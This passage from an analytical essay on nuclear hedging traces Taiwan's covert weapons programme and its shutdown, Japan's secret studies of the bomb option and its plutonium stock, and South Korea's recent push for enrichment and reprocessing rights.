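Within four months the State Department learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing. Taiwan's vice foreign minister seemed bewildered and said he would look into it, so the institute may not have told him. American experts then inspected INER and told its leaders which kinds of research Washington would no longer accept. The leaders sat in silence for several minutes. Unger thought the experts' report confirmed that Taiwan's government had decided to acquire the ability to make a nuclear explosive. In March 1977 an official, probably an IAEA inspector, told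 the Americans about an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. Nobody found any fuel missing.

That spring Unger also questioned Chiang's remark that Taiwan had a nuclear weapons capability but did not intend to produce weapons. A minister soon reported that Chiang saw no need to say more. The position Chiang described is almost exactly what Levite means by hedging.

On 26 March 1977 the Carter administration, which now wanted more than pledges, told Unger to demand that Taiwan suspend the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States and end all work leading towards enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water. It also drafted the reply it wanted from Chiang, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2007) commentary by Burr. Chiang accepted in April, and the two governments recorded the terms in a secret exchange of notes. INER closed its "hot laboratory", which could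 have produced small quantities of plutonium, and stopped the reactor. All but a few of its officials thought the reactor was down for routine maintenance. Unger judged that Taiwan's leaders were making an honest, if reluctant, effort to comply.

In the summer of 1978 another American team found research related to laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. Suspicion centred on the Chungshan institute, whose director, General Tang, had not wanted the team to visit and did not support his government's statements against nuclear weapons work. The team also found that INER had still not converted its plutonium-metal laboratory to other uses, fifteen months after the agreement. In a letter to Chiang, by then president, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance warned that another such incident would force Washington to consider ending nuclear exports (State Department, *Follow-up to Nuclear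 Team Visit*, 1978). A licence to export new power reactors to Taiwan was pending at the time.

Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang told him that the Americans should take the president's word, and that few other countries would put up with such treatment. Within a week he had made his third promise, writing that his government was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production and had "no intention whatsoever" of developing a nuclear weapon or device.

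Some of the discoveries do not show that Chiang had broken his word. The 1976 note covered reprocessing but not enrichment, and Vance accepted in his letter that the laser work was not a deliberate attempt to get round the 1977 agreement, because it had been unclear whether the agreement applied. In a briefing from about September 1978, State Department intelligence found no evidence of a weapons programme, though it thought some INER projects needed watching. But the American embassy concluded in 1978, according to the National Security Archive, that Taiwan was keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons.

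### What Washington left running

The 1977 agreement had a large loophole, because it would let Taiwan run its research reactor on natural uranium for up to two years, or longer if both sides agreed. The State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977) sets out the terms on which Washington offered that December to let the reactor restart. American officials would keep unlimited access to all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities, and Taiwan would ship the used fuel to a site of Washington's choosing. If it proved practicable, engineers would later convert the reactor to low-enriched uranium, which would make it less useful for weapons.

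The two years became nearly ten. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* lists many meetings on the conversion. At one in 1980, INER disparaged the American plan and proposed a partial conversion instead. Taiwan did not agree in writing to a work plan until June 1982. The list of records released by ISCAP (2014), a US declassification panel, suggests that American officials were still writing about help with the conversion on 22 December 1987.

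In March 1986 the diplomat John Negroponte reviewed the fuel problem in a memo, *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel* (Negroponte, 1986), and his main concern was who would pay to ship the fuel. He put the stock at about 2,000 used rods, growing by 180 a year, which amounts to about eleven years of output. If the 1972 estimate of two weapons' worth a year was roughly right, Taiwan was storing enough plutonium for about twenty bombs, all of it still inside the fuel. Negroponte described the safeguards as adequate and the wider talks with Taiwan as very upbeat.

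### A weapon within months of an order

By then, according to David Albright and Andrea Stricker, Taiwan's military was preparing to use that plutonium. Their book is the fullest account of the programme, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* summarises it. Albright and Stricker write that the 1977 agreement only temporarily halted the secret weapons work. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the chief of the general staff, ordered the nuclear institute to become able to produce weapons within three to six months. He chose that period because the military thought Taiwan could hold out only that long after a Chinese attack began.

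Taiwan did not plan to build a stockpile or carry out a nuclear test. Its scientists relied on computer simulation and many experiments with high explosives, and officials disguised the programme as civilian nuclear research or non-nuclear military work. Meanwhile, the government began building a fairly large secret plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's fuel.

This is almost pure hedging, on a much shorter timetable than anything South Korea attempted. The plan was also strange, because if both of Hau's numbers were right, the first bomb might have been ready just as the island's defences gave way. Albright and Stricker found no developed strategy for using the weapons, only an apparent belief that announcing a bomb would deter China.

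Much of the inside detail comes from Chang Hsien-yi, an army colonel and nuclear engineer who became INER's deputy director. He worked on the simulation codes and spied for the CIA. Barnes & Noble describes the book's other evidence as declassified American documents, Mandarin-language sources and many interviews with former officials, including people who had inspected the programme.

Chang was well placed to know about the programme, but he has a stake in how it is remembered. He has spent decades answering the charge of treason, and his decision looks better the more dangerous the programme was. The Taipei Times (2017) reported him saying that he had feared ambitious politicians might use the weapons. In a 2025 CNN interview, Eric Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, he spoke more about the risk of war with China and the shock of the Chernobyl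 disaster. These reasons are compatible, but his dates differ. He told Cheung that CIA agents approached him in 1980, while the Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* reports that he gave the year as 1982. Albright and Stricker are not neutral about him either, since they call him a patriot and want Taiwan's government to recognise his heroism.

Still, the main point does not depend on him, because American officials saw the facilities themselves in 1988 and Hau described the weapons programme in his own book in 2000. The readiness target is harder to check, and Taiwan was probably a long way from meeting it. Cheung writes that proliferation experts thought the programme was near completion, but Burr says that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium, and the plant meant to do so was unfinished. Burr also mentions a senior Taiwanese officer's claim that Taiwan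 achieved a controlled nuclear reaction around this time, but every working reactor produces one, and Taiwan's had been running since 1973.

### January 1988

Chang became a regular CIA informant in 1984. Every few months he met an officer he knew as Mark at safe houses in Taipei. He answered questions about INER's projects, checked intelligence the agency already had, and handed over photographs of documents.

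In January 1988 the CIA took Chang Hsien-yi and his family out of Taiwan. President Chiang died the same month. Albright and Stricker say that the Reagan administration had decided in 1987 to end the programme because it expected Chiang to die soon. Taiwan was also moving from martial law to elections, and American officials feared that Hau might seize power and order the bombs built.

Soon after Chang disappeared, American officials visited the INER compound and found a hot cell, a shielded room where operators handle highly radioactive material by remote control. The hot cell broke Taiwan's earlier promises, and Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and shut the research reactor. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) summarised press reports from that March, which described the separation plant as a secret construction project that Taiwan had now stopped. Taiwan repeatedly denied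 any plan to make weapons, but the new president, Lee Teng-hui, signed a memorandum renouncing the research. American specialists oversaw the removal of the heavy water and used fuel, and workers filled the separation plant with fifty truckloads of concrete, most of the island's output for a day, to make it unusable.

### Why the promises failed

Keeping Chiang's promise depended on soldiers and scientists who had not been consulted and who stayed in their jobs. The 1977 agreement required INER to change its research but left the institute under military influence, with the same staff and, before long, the same reactor. American officials knew this was a weakness, and Burr writes that they suspected some scientists and technicians were still strongly interested in weapons work despite the political agreement. In June 1977 the embassy warned against complacency, partly because Taiwan's fear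 of China would remain, for some people, an argument for the bomb. Organised programmes to move weapons scientists into other work came later, in other countries.

We do not know whether Chiang was lying. Albright and Stricker describe leaders who went to extreme lengths to disguise the programme, and it is hard to believe that a general could order an institute to be ready to build a bomb in 1985 without the president's knowledge. But their summary attributes the order to Hau, not Chiang. The records that might show Chiang's part in the programme are Taiwanese, and Burr noted in 1999 that the programme's inner history had yet to be told.

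Taiwan is also a warning about inspection, because hardly any other government has given a foreign power this much access. American teams could visit any nuclear facility, the IAEA was measuring and sealing fuel, and Chiang had even offered to pay for American scientists to live and work in Taiwan's laboratories. These arrangements worked fairly well in the 1970s. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (Institute for Science and International Security, 1997) gives IAEA inspectors much of the credit for uncovering that decade's secret work, and European diplomats and companies provided other leads.

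In the 1980s, the decisive evidence came from an informant, Chang. Safeguards track nuclear material, but an unfinished separation plant contains none and simulation codes require none. Albright told Cheung that American officials did not know how to get past Taiwan's civilian cover stories until Chang gave them evidence that Taiwan could not deny. His help may have mattered more as proof than as a first warning, since the CIA was asking him to confirm things it had heard elsewhere. Albright and Stricker think other spies were reporting in the 1970s, but a government cannot count on having a well-placed informant.

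Taiwan therefore fits the residue claim better than South Korea does, since it stopped under threat and then built a more serious hedge. But it is unclear whether the threats drove it to do so. In January 1979 the United States switched its recognition from Taipei to Beijing, and the American defence treaty was due to lapse. That month the embassy reported that a senior official had argued at a defence symposium for developing nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others at the meeting objected strongly. As in South Korea, the fear of losing a protector could explain the hedge without the threats.

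### Why the second halt held

Taiwan's security problem was no smaller after 1988 than before. China still claimed the island, and Taiwan still could not be sure of American help. In 1977 the United States could already have made nearly all the threats that Taiwan faced in 1988, when defiance would have meant losing reactor fuel, imports for its defence industry and its closest ally. Albright and Stricker credit the outcome to this pressure, which they say Taiwan could not resist, but it does not explain why the second halt lasted and the first did not.

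Taiwan certainly lost more physical capability in the 1988 shutdown than in 1977. In 1977 it kept the reactor and its growing stock of fuel, and it built the programme of the 1980s around them. Starting in 1988, it lost the reactor, the heavy water and the separation plant within a year, and most of the fuel within a few years. The government also moved INER under the civilian Atomic Energy Council. Restarting the programme would have required a new source of plutonium, and American officials were still watching closely. A leaked cable, the American Institute in Taiwan's *2004 AIT-TECRO JSCCNC* (2004), shows that sixteen years after the shutdown the two sides were discussing environmental samples from the 1980s.

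Taiwan's politics changed in the same months. Lee was a reformer, and Taiwan became a full democracy in the 1990s. Burr points out that authoritarian rule had let earlier leaders ignore public opinion when making nuclear decisions.

One case is not enough to separate these causes, but they seem to have had different effects. Removing the plants made a restart slow and easy to spot, and the change of government meant that nobody in power ordered one. The scientists remained, however. Hau suggested in a diary entry, quoted on the advocacy page *Nuclear Weapons in Taiwan*, that unofficial research might have continued after Lee signed the memorandum. He wrote that it was natural for a few scientists not to give up their achievements, and asked whether Taiwan would have to kill them to satisfy America. If such research did continue, it came to nothing without a reactor or a sponsor, which suggests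 that leftover expertise is much less dangerous once the material is gone.

Some Taiwanese regret the outcome. Alexander Huang, a strategic studies scholar at Tamkang University, told Cheung that Chang was a traitor and that the weapons would have been useful in bargaining with Beijing. But in 2016 the defence ministry repeated that it would not develop, acquire or store nuclear weapons (CNA, 2016). Taiwan relies instead on conventional missiles and aircraft, which Hunter argues in *The Changing Global Politics of Nuclear Weapons* could threaten some of the forces behind China's nuclear deterrent.

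Taiwan could still build a bomb in principle, but Albright and Stricker think it is unlikely ever to revive the programme, because the reactor has closed and too many of the people have gone. They estimate that rebuilding the infrastructure and workforce would take several years, whereas in 1985 Hau had wanted to be able to build a bomb within six months. The longer timeline puts Taiwan at or beyond the outer edge of Levite's definition of hedging.

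## Japan's secret studies of the weapons option and its fuel cycle

The United States stopped South Korea and Taiwan from separating plutonium but let Japan go ahead. Japan now owns about 5,550 significant quantities of separated plutonium, although most of it is in Britain and France. Japanese officials have also studied the weapons option several times since the 1960s. None of the known studies recommended building a bomb, but some recommended keeping the ability to build one.

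### The Cabinet Research Office reports

Most of the early studies came from the Cabinet Research Office, an intelligence agency under the cabinet that cooperated with the CIA. *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration* (Kishi, 2018) identifies at least seventeen reports on nuclear policy that the office commissioned between 1963 and 1970. Much of the account rests on an interview with Minro Shigaki, the official who ran the work. Shigaki said the office chose its topics and scholars in secret and took no instructions from the prime minister's staff. The reports are therefore better evidence of what well-connected experts advised than of what ministers wanted.

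China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Six weeks later Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, completed a secret report on how Japan should respond. He saw some logic in a Japanese bomb, since American protection might become less reliable once China had hydrogen bombs and missiles. But he thought Japan could not afford a force strong enough to face both China and the Soviet Union, and he expected strong opposition from Washington and the Japanese public. Wakaizumi advised the government to hedge by relying on American nuclear weapons while keeping a latent ability to build its own, in case that ever became unavoidable. Japan could demonstrate this ability through civil nuclear power and by launching satellites on its own rockets.

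Eisaku Sato, who had just become prime minister, met President Lyndon Johnson in January 1965 and told him that if the Chinese had nuclear weapons, the Japanese should have them too. Johnson promised to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and Sato assured him that Japan would not acquire them. Kishi finds it hard to believe that Wakaizumi's report did not influence Sato, but has no direct proof.

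In March 1967 the political scientist Teiji Yabe and Kiichi Saeki, a former president of the National Defense College, briefed Sato in person. They probably gave him a report, of which only seven pages survive. They advised against an independent arsenal, partly because Washington might take it as a sign of distrust. That December Sato announced that Japan would not possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country, a policy known as the three non-nuclear principles.

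The best-known study began in January 1968, when the nuclear chemist Hidetake Kakihana, the political scientists Yonosuke Nagai and Michio Royama, and the journalist Hisashi Maeda started meeting about once a month. Their first volume, finished that September, dealt with whether Japan could build nuclear weapons. Japan would have to use plutonium, because it could not enrich uranium. The used fuel from the reactors at Tokai might contain about 100 kg of plutonium for each year of operation, but the fuel was under safeguards and Japan had no plant to reprocess it. The group estimated that a bomb would take six years and at least four tests, and a missile guidance system probably at least eight years. A modest nuclear force would cost an average of 61.2 billion yen a year for ten years, and a small but advanced one more than three times as much. They concluded that a few plutonium bombs would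 be relatively easy to make, but that a militarily useful force would be very hard to build.

In its second volume, from January 1970, the group considered whether Japan should acquire nuclear weapons and concluded that they would not make the country safer. Half of the population and much of the industry lay in one coastal belt, so Japan could not withstand even one hydrogen bomb. Unlike France, it faced two nuclear-armed adversaries, and a Japanese bomb would alarm China and make both superpowers suspicious.

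When the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* revealed the study in 1994, many people took it as proof of secret research on a bomb. Kishi thinks this was misleading. The covers carried no secrecy stamp, and in 1970 Royama published the second volume as a book chapter and in the research office's journal. Kishi infers that the office wanted to persuade the public of the case against nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but Shigaki said nobody had planned to release the findings, and Royama thought the office had held the report back because it could not predict the conclusions. Both publications contained only the second volume, so the technical half, on how Japan might make bombs, may well have stayed private.

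Even so, the technical half would have been a poor plan for a government that wanted a bomb, because it relied on a British-supplied reactor and Japan would have had to break the safeguards terms of its agreement with Britain. The Japanese group did not explore the more practical route that an American study of the mid-1960s had assumed, a heavy-water reactor running on natural uranium free of safeguards.

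### What the diplomats wanted to keep

The Foreign Ministry was more interested in keeping the option open. In February 1969 its officials met West German counterparts in Hakone, when both countries were deciding whether to sign the NPT. According to West German papers described in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan discussed with W. Germany in 1969 possibility of going nuclear* (2010), the head of the Japanese delegation said that Japan could make nuclear weapons if a threat arose on the Korean Peninsula. He also suggested that the two countries cooperate to free themselves from the United States.

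The Japanese broadcaster NHK reported in 2010 that the Japanese side had gone further, saying that Japan might have to consider nuclear weapons within 10 to 15 years and already had the technology to extract the material for them. The Foreign Ministry investigated and could not confirm this from its own papers. After also questioning Egon Bahr, who had attended as West Germany's head of policy planning, it concluded that it could not rule out that some of the remarks had been made. If Japanese officials claimed to have the technology, they were exaggerating, because the country's first reprocessing plant was years from completion.

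Between May and September 1969, a committee of senior officials from across the ministry drafted a paper on foreign policy for the 1970s. In the key passage, translated by Hughes (2007) in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)*, the committee wrote that Japan would not hold nuclear weapons for the present, but should "always maintain the economic and technological potential to manufacture a nuclear device" and not let others restrain it. Kumao Kaneko, who helped prepare the paper, told Hughes that this view had significant support in both the ministry and parliament.

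The paper is the strongest evidence that Japanese officials wanted a hedge, but connecting it to any particular plant is hard. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Decision To Ensure Nuclear-Arms Potential Revealed*, which relayed a Japanese newspaper's disclosure of the paper in 1994, reported that the ministry believed Japan already had the potential the paper described. If it did, the government did not need to build anything new to carry out the policy.

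Takuya Kubo, head of the Defense Agency's Defense Bureau, made a similar recommendation in a 1971 memo quoted in Samuels and Schoff's *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*. Kubo saw little military use in a Japanese bomb, because so small and crowded a country would always lose more than it gained in a nuclear exchange. Yet he wanted Japan to be able to develop a considerable nuclear capability at any time, mainly to influence the United States, which would worry about proliferation and so want to preserve the alliance.

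### The defence studies of 1981 and 1995

Members of the National Defense College, the Defense Agency's main policy research arm, studied the question again in 1981, when the Soviet threat was growing. According to the Japan Times, they concluded that Japan could build simple atomic bombs but would need full American support to develop the delivery vehicles for tactical and theatre nuclear weapons.

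The Japan Defense Agency's *Concerning the Problem of the Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) was part of a wider review of Japanese strategy after the Cold War. Hughes reports that the agency's top civil servant, Shigeru Hatakeyama, requested the study. It examined whether Japan still needed American nuclear protection now that the Soviet Union had collapsed, what kind of nuclear option might suit Japan, and how Japan could explain such an option to the rest of the world.

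They considered several futures. If the alliance and the NPT survived but a neighbour moved towards a bomb, they thought a Japanese bomb would speed up proliferation and weaken American protection for no purpose. If both the alliance and the treaty collapsed, they doubted that a trading nation with crowded cities could protect itself with nuclear weapons. They also rejected a Japanese bomb in the cases in between, even one in which Washington suggested it. They recommended relying on the United States and working to keep its promises credible. Their closing recommendations don't mention keeping enrichment or reprocessing as insurance.

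Hughes treats the paper as a fair guide to the Defense Agency's preferences, although it was never official policy. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that published a translation, found a long-standing consensus among Japanese security officials that a bomb would never help to defend the country. This finding supported the group's campaign for Washington to narrow the role of its own nuclear weapons, but it is consistent with what the Defense Agency wrote.

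### The dispute over Tokai

Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai on the coast north-east of Tokyo, was the large plant that South Korean ministers had complained about in 1975. According to *Japan's Plutonium Program* (Kitamura, 1996), it could separate about 450 kg of fissile plutonium a year, more than twenty times the output of the plant that the United States made South Korea cancel. But Japan needed American consent to start it, because a 1972 amendment to the two countries' nuclear agreement required a joint decision on any new reprocessing plant.

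When Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, the plant was almost ready, and he wanted Japan not to open it. The Japan Times' *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013) reports that in February an American arms control official told a Japanese diplomat that plutonium from power reactors could be used in weapons. Japanese negotiators replied that Japan had a right to its own plutonium fuel because it bought most of its oil from the Middle East. They also reminded the Americans how much Japan had suffered from its dependence on oil during the Second World War. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the issue a matter of "life or death".

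By April two Japanese representatives were outlining a possible settlement to Joseph Nye, the State Department official responsible for non-proliferation, according to the State Department's *Non-Proliferation and Reprocessing in Japan* (1977). One of them, Ryukichi Imai, had been a guest at meetings of the 1968 study group. Carter's officials disagreed about how hard to push. The new American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, warned Carter that stopping the plant would damage relations with Japan, and persuaded him to give way (The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003)). Smith, Holbrooke and Nye noted in July that Mansfield considered the plant the most critical issue between the two countries (*Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (1977)).

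The compromise with Washington let Japan process up to 99 tons of used American-origin fuel at the plant. According to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Japan also agreed to store the plutonium for an initial two years instead of turning it into reactor fuel, and accepted that plutonium posed a serious proliferation danger.

Even these limits did not last. The two governments extended the agreement until April 1981. That January, Washington allowed another 50 tons in return for Japan's promise to take no step towards a new reprocessing plant before June, according to a State Department (1981) telegram. The Reagan administration relaxed American control over Tokai that October. Mansfield had called the restrictions a "thorn in the Japanese side", while Senator John Glenn objected to making an exception for Japan (National Security Archive's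 *U.S.-Japan Negotiations Over Reprocessing, Plutonium Use* (2019)). In 1988 a new agreement replaced case-by-case approval with thirty years of advance American consent to all the civilian plutonium activities that Japan had proposed.

Japan's size and importance as an ally explain much of this, but timing also mattered. The South Korean project was at an early stage when Washington intervened, while the Tokai plant was complete. The United States had also spent two decades encouraging Japan's nuclear industry. Kitamura traces this encouragement to President Dwight Eisenhower, who wanted to tie Japan to the West and open a market for American reactors. By 1969 American officials were cooperating with Japan on fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. It would have been awkward to tell Japan eight years later that plutonium was too dangerous for it to have. Japan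 also had no weapons programme, unlike South Korea.

### Rokkasho and the plutonium stock

Tokai was a pilot plant. Its successor, at the northern village of Rokkasho, is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Since used fuel is roughly 1 per cent plutonium, the plant would produce about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year at full operation, or 1,000 significant quantities.

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, the company building the Rokkasho plant, originally planned to finish it in 1997. It has since postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *1,450 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Newly Generated in Japan*. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's accounts for 2025, *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan*, still list Rokkasho as under construction and Tokai as under decommissioning. In September 2026, nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear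 power, but headwinds remain* described a fuel-cycle policy with no clear way forward.

Japan separated no plutonium in 2025 and used none in its reactors. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, puts the stock at 44.4 tonnes at the end of that year. Of this, 21.7 tonnes were in Britain and 12.8 tonnes in France, where Japanese power companies had sent used fuel for reprocessing. The remaining 9.9 tonnes, held in Japan, amount to about 1,240 significant quantities, and the plant that South Korea gave up would have needed almost 500 years to separate that much.

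The Japanese government could not quickly turn this stock into weapons. About 7 of the 9.9 tonnes are mostly in powder form, as plutonium mixed with uranium, and most of the rest is in finished fuel. Engineers would have to separate the plutonium from the uranium and convert it to metal. This is much easier than reprocessing used fuel, because fresh fuel is not intensely radioactive. Only about two-thirds of the plutonium is fissile. Samuels and Schoff think that such plutonium would make a bomb harder, but not impossible, to build, and that Japan would more likely use highly enriched uranium from its centrifuges at Rokkasho. IAEA inspectors also monitor the stock, and in June 2026 the agency again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

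Japan's Atomic Energy Commission announced in 2018 that it would reduce the country's plutonium stock, reportedly in part because of American and Chinese pressure, according to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang*. Yet the total at the end of 2025 was almost exactly the 44.3 tonnes Japan had held at the end of 2011.

### Whether Japan is hedging

Levite called Japan the most salient example of nuclear hedging, and Samuels and Schoff agree. They describe a strategy in which Japan repeatedly seeks American promises of protection and keeps the basis for its own weapons in case those promises fail. Besides the papers of 1969 and 1971, they point to the solid-fuel rockets that Japan developed for its space programme and to politicians who have defended nuclear power as a latent deterrent. Japanese governments have also kept the option legally open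 by maintaining since 1957 that the constitution permits nuclear weapons if these are the minimum needed for self-defence.

Hughes accepts that the legal position leaves some room for the hedging theory, but he finds no coherent national strategy behind the plants and argues that energy security explains them better. Japan has little fuel of its own, and it has also paid for foreign oil exploration, energy efficiency and a wider mix of fuels. The timing supports his view, since the Atomic Energy Commission set out its plan for domestic reprocessing and breeder reactors in 1956, eight years before China's first nuclear test. Many other countries considered this a sensible use of uranium at the time.

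Energy security doesn't easily explain why Japan persisted after most of those countries gave up. An American memo published by the National Security Archive shows that officials in Washington had learned of private Japanese findings about reprocessing after Carter announced his policy, and took them as strong confirmation that large-scale reprocessing was uneconomic even for Japan. A natural suspicion is that the Japanese government kept paying because it wanted the plutonium for another purpose.

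But large public projects often continue after they stop making economic sense. Kitamura describes a programme in which ministries, research bodies, power companies, banks and builders all had a stake, and experts were afraid to criticise it openly. Towns near the plants depended on the subsidies. Kitamura gives Rokkasho's share as 1.5 billion yen or $150 million a year. These figures differ by a factor of ten, but even the smaller is a lot of money for a village. The political scientist Jacques Hymans has argued that the number of Japanese institutions able to block a change of nuclear policy is itself a barrier to a bomb, but the same institutions could just as easily block the closure of a reprocessing plant.

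Rokkasho's long delay adds little to the case against a hedge, because Japan already had tonnes of plutonium from Tokai and from Europe. The delay shows that the plant was not urgent, but the weapons option never depended on it, and a hedge does not need more than a thousand bombs' worth of material.

A secret study that rejects the bomb is weak evidence of hedging, because any competent defence ministry would consider building one after a neighbour did. It is strong evidence only if it also recommends keeping the means to build one. Wakaizumi, the Foreign Ministry committee and Kubo all recommended this between 1964 and 1971. The known findings of the later defence studies include no such advice.

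Japan probably built its fuel cycle mainly for energy, but some officials appear to have seen its military value early and wanted to preserve it. Under the definition used here, at least those officials were hedging in those years. It is much less clear that the weapons option has kept the plants open since then, and no known record shows ministers continuing reprocessing to preserve that option.

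### How far outsiders coerced Japan

American policy influenced Japan's decision not to build nuclear weapons, apparently more through reassurance than coercion. Samuels and Schoff write that Sato changed course when he met firm American opposition to proliferation, and Wakaizumi and the Defense Agency both counted damage to the alliance among the drawbacks of a bomb. But Sato's own advisers gave him several other reasons to refrain, and Johnson promised him protection. Some historians suspect that Sato had talked about a bomb to get such a promise.

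Japan's NPT membership does not fit the idea of coercion well either. The government complained that the treaty discriminated against states without nuclear weapons, and took six years to ratify it. According to Samuels and Schoff, Japan ratified only after Washington had given it much more freedom to handle and reprocess nuclear fuel. Carter then tried to withdraw some of that freedom. The Tokai dispute was the clearest attempt to coerce Japan, but it concerned a civilian plant, and Washington largely gave way.

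Japan is therefore closer to the voluntary renouncers than to South Korea or Taiwan, and it is evidence against the residue claim. It kept far more capability than either, largely because nobody forced it to close its plants. Its officials also wrote openly, at least to one another, about keeping a weapons option. Their main worry, like that of officials in Seoul and Taipei, was that American protection might one day fail, but Japanese officials had this worry without first being forced to give anything up.

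## What the recurring nuclear debates in South Korea and Japan show

Politicians in South Korea and Japan have argued publicly about nuclear weapons for roughly twenty years. The wish for the bomb is stronger in South Korea, where Washington stopped a weapons programme in the 1970s, than in Japan, where it let a plutonium industry grow. We would expect this difference if American coercion had left a lasting wish for the bomb, but South Korea also borders a nuclear-armed enemy, so the difference alone proves little. The timing of the debates and what politicians ask for in them are better evidence.

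### South Korea: from talk of a bomb to a request for enrichment

Since the early 2010s, surveys have usually found that most South Koreans favour a national nuclear weapon, with support often around 70 per cent in recent years. Support drops sharply when pollsters mention consequences such as economic sanctions or the departure of American troops, so the headline figures mostly measure approval of a bomb without those consequences. The figures also don't show why people want a bomb. Supporters may be worried about North Korea, distrust Washington, or still resent what happened to Park Chung-hee's programme.

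Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative president, was the most senior politician to raise the idea. In January 2023 he said that if the North Korean threat worsened, South Korea might host American tactical nuclear weapons or build its own. Three months later he and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration. The United States set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, in which the two governments discuss how American nuclear weapons would help defend South Korea, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT. That July an American nuclear-armed submarine visited a South Korean port.

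Talk of a bomb may also have harmed South Korea. In December 2024 the US Energy Department designated it a "sensitive country", a label for states that pose a proliferation risk (Davenport, 2025, *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*). At the time, Yoon was facing impeachment for declaring martial law, and he later lost office.

His successor, the centre-left Lee Jae-myung, is not calling for nuclear weapons, but his government wants to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. The Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy* (2026) describes this as a once mainly conservative goal that now has support across the political spectrum. Fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to get, so an enrichment plant would bring South Korea closer to a weapon than anything Yoon did, even though the goal sounds much more modest than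 his remark.

The government's stated reasons are commercial, and a country with no military interest could give them too. South Korea runs 26 reactors, which supply about 30 per cent of its electricity, and depends on imported enriched uranium to fuel them. It is also short of storage for used fuel and would like to offer fuel to the countries that buy its reactors. Orta (2026), in *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*, shows that South Korean negotiators were already making these arguments in the early 2010s.

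### What Washington promised, and what has happened since

President Donald Trump met Lee in South Korea on 29 October 2025. In a fact sheet published on 13 November, the White House wrote that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The process must be consistent with American law and with the two countries' 123 agreement, which American law requires before major civil nuclear exports. The White House also said it had approved South Korea building nuclear-powered attack submarines, and promised to work with Seoul on finding fuel for them. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* notes that this does not seem to commit the United States to transfer any material or technology.

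Under the existing 123 agreement, from 2015, South Korea may enrich or reprocess with American-supplied material or technology only with American consent. The agreement also set up a joint commission to look for an acceptable way for South Korea to enrich uranium up to 20 per cent. In 2013 the chief American negotiator, Robert Einhorn, had described his government's position as "not now" rather than "no, never". One American worry was that a South Korean plant would end a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas promised to have no enrichment or reprocessing facilities. North Korea had repeatedly broken that promise, but Washington still hoped to hold it to the terms one day. Trump's pledge was therefore a change of policy, although it left the old procedure in place.

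The submarines make Seoul's civilian explanation harder to assess. In May 2026 the defence ministry published a plan to build them in South Korea, run them on low-enriched uranium and launch the first in the mid-2030s. The 123 agreement rules out any military use of American-supplied material, so the fuel would need a separate agreement. A foreign ministry spokesman said the talks on enrichment were "purely for civilian and commercial purposes", but Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* (2026) described the request for enrichment rights as supporting the submarine plan. Davenport (2026), in *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, takes the plan to mean that South Korea will produce the fuel itself, and warns that the same technology could make weapons-grade uranium.

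Senior officials from both countries met in Seoul on 2 and 3 June 2026 to start carrying out the pledge. They planned a second round for July but did not set a date. IANS's *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio on nuclear* (2026) attributed this partly to Washington's focus on the Middle East. Lee and Trump discussed the submarines, enrichment and reprocessing for about half an hour at the United Nations in September, according to Sabah's *Güney Kore ve ABD'den kritik görüşme* (2026).

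That did not restart the talks. Lee's National Security Office has acknowledged that delays to South Korean investment projects in the United States, part of the $350 billion Seoul promised in the same deal, held up the talks, as Ji (2026) reports in *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*. After the Democrats won the November midterm elections, Seoul had to persuade them too. Song (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Financial News that both main South Korean parties were preparing to lobby them. On 24 November the two governments still had no date for more talks on submarines and no arrangement for the fuel, according to Bahk (2026) in *Lee's new security team faces strains with US, tensions with North Korea*. A year after the pledge, South Korea has gained no new ability to make bomb material.

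### Japan: hosting American weapons or building Japanese ones

Most of Japan's recent debate concerns the third of Sato's non-nuclear principles, the ban on letting nuclear weapons into the country. Relaxing it would let American ships or aircraft bring in nuclear weapons that would stay under American control. Japan would get no bomb material and no practice in designing warheads, so hosting the weapons is not hedging as defined here. *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles* (Kuramitsu, 2026) argues that hosting could even reduce Japan's incentive to build its own bomb, by strengthening American deterrence.

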